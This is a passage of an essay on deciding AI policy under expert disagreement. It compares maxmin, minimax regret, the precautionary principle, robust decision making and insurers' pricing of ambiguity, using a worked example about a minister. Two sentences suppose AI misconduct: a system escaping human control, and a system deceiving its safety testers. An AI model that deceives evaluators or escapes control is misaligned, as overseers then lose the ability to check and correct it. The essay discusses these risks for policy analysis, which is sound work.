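Whether preparing for the worst means restricting AI depends on which worst cases are considered. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* describes a choice between a known policy and a new one in which the known policy is always the maxmin choice (the one with the best worst case), because the new one might turn out worse. If the known policy is to let companies develop AI freely, the maxmin rule would favor it over any restriction that might do more harm than good.

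Suppose the minister's precaution costs 20% of the loss, well below the maxmin limit. A sixth expert then warns that enforcing it would require worldwide surveillance, and estimates that this would add a 30% risk of a permanent dictatorship, which would be as bad as the catastrophe. The worst-case expected loss with the precaution is now 20% + 49.5% + 30%, or 99.5%, compared with 99% for doing nothing, so adding one pessimistic expert reverses the decision. Minimax regret also favors doing nothing, because the largest regret is about 50% for acting and 29.5% for doing nothing.

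The minister should apply the same standard of evidence to the sixth expert's 30% and to the 99%. The minister could exclude the 30% as unsupported, but sceptics would exclude the 99% on the same grounds.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to write this kind of reasoning into policy. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), a paper about giving AI systems a limited legal status, lists three conditions for applying the principle under European law. There must be scientific uncertainty about a possible harm, the harm must be serious or irreversible, and doing nothing must carry a greater risk than proportionate preventive measures.

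AI catastrophe easily meets the condition about uncertainty, and by definition it would be serious. It is less clear whether it would be irreversible. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) points out that nuclear regulators could revise their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima, whereas people who warn of an AI takeover usually describe it as final. The paper also gives the counter-argument that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable.

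The condition about doing nothing is the hardest to check, because it requires comparing the two risks, and the experts disagree about that comparison. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) finds the same difficulty in the debate about whether to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer. If precautions are warranted only above some threshold of probability, people who can't tell whether the probability is above it can't apply the principle with confidence.

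The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to avoid this in 2006 by defining a core precautionary principle that doesn't need probabilities. He borrowed John Rawls's conditions for when it is reasonable to prepare for the worst. People must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and find some possible outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, so that the principle doesn't apply to every imaginable disaster.

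The evidence on forecasting gives good reason to think that reliable probabilities are missing, and extinction is as unacceptable as an outcome can be. People differ on the condition about gains. Someone comfortable and healthy may care little about becoming several times richer, as in the main version of Growiec and Prettner's model, but someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what AI could do for medicine. Sceptics such as Marc Andreessen would say that the feared outcome isn't realistic. Gardiner's principle therefore still leaves a dispute about AI, but a more manageable one, because people can argue about whether a danger is realistic without agreeing on its probability.

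The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, because regulation creates risks too. He accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes: when governments can't estimate probabilities, they should pay special attention to the worst outcomes, while still counting the costs and dangers of the precautions themselves. The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes a similar test of consistency, which rejects a precaution if the evidence for it would equally justify a precaution against it. He would then choose the least costly of the measures that pass.

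Requiring developers to report serious accidents would probably pass Steel's test, because nobody has described a realistic way for such reports to cause a catastrophe. A permanent worldwide ban is much more doubtful, because anyone who accepts a speculative argument about AI takeover as sufficient reason for the ban should also accept a speculative argument about the tyranny needed to enforce it as sufficient reason against it.

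Unknown dangers give a further reason for caution. The economists Grant and Quiggin, whom *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses, compare an option that people understand well with one that is open to "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only the known risks will make the second option look better than it is. Carpenter and colleagues think AI is an extreme case, because analysts can't even list the events that they would need to assign probabilities to. This reasoning supports moving slowly with unfamiliar systems, but it gives less support to an unfamiliar kind of world government, which could also bring unpleasant surprises.

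### Policies that do tolerably everywhere

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, developed robust decision making, a method for finding a plan that does acceptably in nearly all possible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan in thousands of futures. They look for conditions shared by the futures in which it fails, change the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again.

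Such a plan can be one that no single expert would choose. Suppose the minister has three options, with costs again measured as shares of the loss.

| Policy | Expected loss if the risk is 0.01% | Expected loss if the risk is 99% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.01% | 99% | 59% |
| Partial measure: costs 22%, halves the risk | 22% | 71.5% | 31.5% |
| Ban: costs 40%, removes the risk | 40% | 40% | 40% |

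Anyone who puts the risk below 40% should prefer doing nothing, and anyone who puts it above that should prefer the ban. The partial measure is never best, but it has the smallest maximum regret. Maxmin favours the ban, and maximality permits all three. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares maximality with a stricter rule called E-admissibility. This rule permits an option only if it is best under at least one probability in the set, so the minister would have to reject the partial measure.

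E-admissibility seems too strict here. The partial measure would be a poor choice if the minister knew the risk, but the minister doesn't, and a policy that avoids both large mistakes has some value. Whether that value is worth 22% of the loss is a matter of judgement.

Sometimes a government can also apply a precaution to only part of AI development. Manski shows that when planners can split patients between two medical treatments, minimax regret favours using both, which balances the two possible errors. Suppose the minister's original precaution costs 10% of the loss, and its cost and benefit are both proportional to how widely the country applies it. Minimax regret then favours applying it to about 80% of AI development, which lowers the largest possible regret from 10% of the loss to 8%. A formula in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the same result.

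Partial protection could plausibly bring proportional benefits when accidents affect one hospital or one bank at a time. This is much less plausible for a system that escapes human control, because a single unprotected developer might be enough to cause the disaster. Covering 80% of development could then cost 80% as much as full coverage and achieve very little.

These methods are further along in climate policy. Scientists have several dozen climate models and no agreed way to pick the best, and many studies combine them into a single forecast. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio instead treated each credible model as possibly correct and used minimax regret to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. AI policy doesn't yet have models of that quality. A computer can test a plan in thousands of futures only if somebody has described how AI, companies and governments would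 behave in each, so the tests will again leave out the futures nobody thought of.

Even without a computer model, a government can look for ways its plan could fail. Relying on voluntary safety tests, for example, fails if a system can deceive its testers or if one company refuses to take part. The government could then add independent inspectors and prepare a legal power to halt a dangerous project, without using it yet. Preparing the power does little harm if the sceptics are right and saves time if they are wrong. The main danger is that a future government might abuse the power, so the plan should also limit its use.

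### How people and insurers respond to disagreement

People seem to dislike disagreement between experts more than they dislike vagueness. In studies in the 1990s, the psychologist Michael Smithson compared two situations that give equivalent information. In one, two sources agree on a vague statement, and in the other, they make precise statements that contradict each other. Most people preferred the vague agreement and found the conflicting sources less credible.

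In a 2011 study, Laure Cabantous, Howard Kunreuther and two colleagues asked professional insurers in the United States to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. In some cases experts agreed on an exact probability, in others they agreed only on a range, and in others each group of experts gave a different exact figure. Insurers charged more when the probability was uncertain than when experts agreed on an exact figure. They charged more for flood and hurricane cover when experts disagreed than when experts agreed on a range, but less for fire cover.

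Charging more for an uncertain probability is often prudent. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 homes and knows that each has an independent 1% chance of a fire. It can expect about 1,000 fires, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than about 60. If instead the true rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the average is still 1,000 fires, but the insurer will face either about 500 or about 1,500. Covering more homes doesn't help, because an error in the estimated rate affects all of them. The insurer has to hold enough money for 1,500 fires, and it charges more to cover the cost of doing so.

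The same dislike of unknown odds is harder to justify for a single small bet. Ellsberg noted that players who can choose their colour could toss a coin to decide. They would then have a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contained, so they would have no reason to pay extra for the urn with the known mixture.

A government deciding about AI is much more like the insurer. A mistaken belief about how advanced systems behave would affect everybody at once, and a coin toss can't remove the uncertainty. Some extra caution under ambiguity is therefore reasonable, but the government should be as wary of restrictions with uncertain effects as it is of the technology.

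The additional dislike of open disagreement is also partly reasonable. When one expert says 0.01% and another says 99%, at least one of them has badly misjudged the danger, which is a reason to trust the whole field less. But the insurers treated fires and floods differently, which suggests that they were also reacting to what they thought had caused the disagreement. And a ministry that merely disliked open disagreement could hide it by asking its experts to sign a joint statement that the risk is "between 0.01% and 99%", which they could all do without changing their minds.
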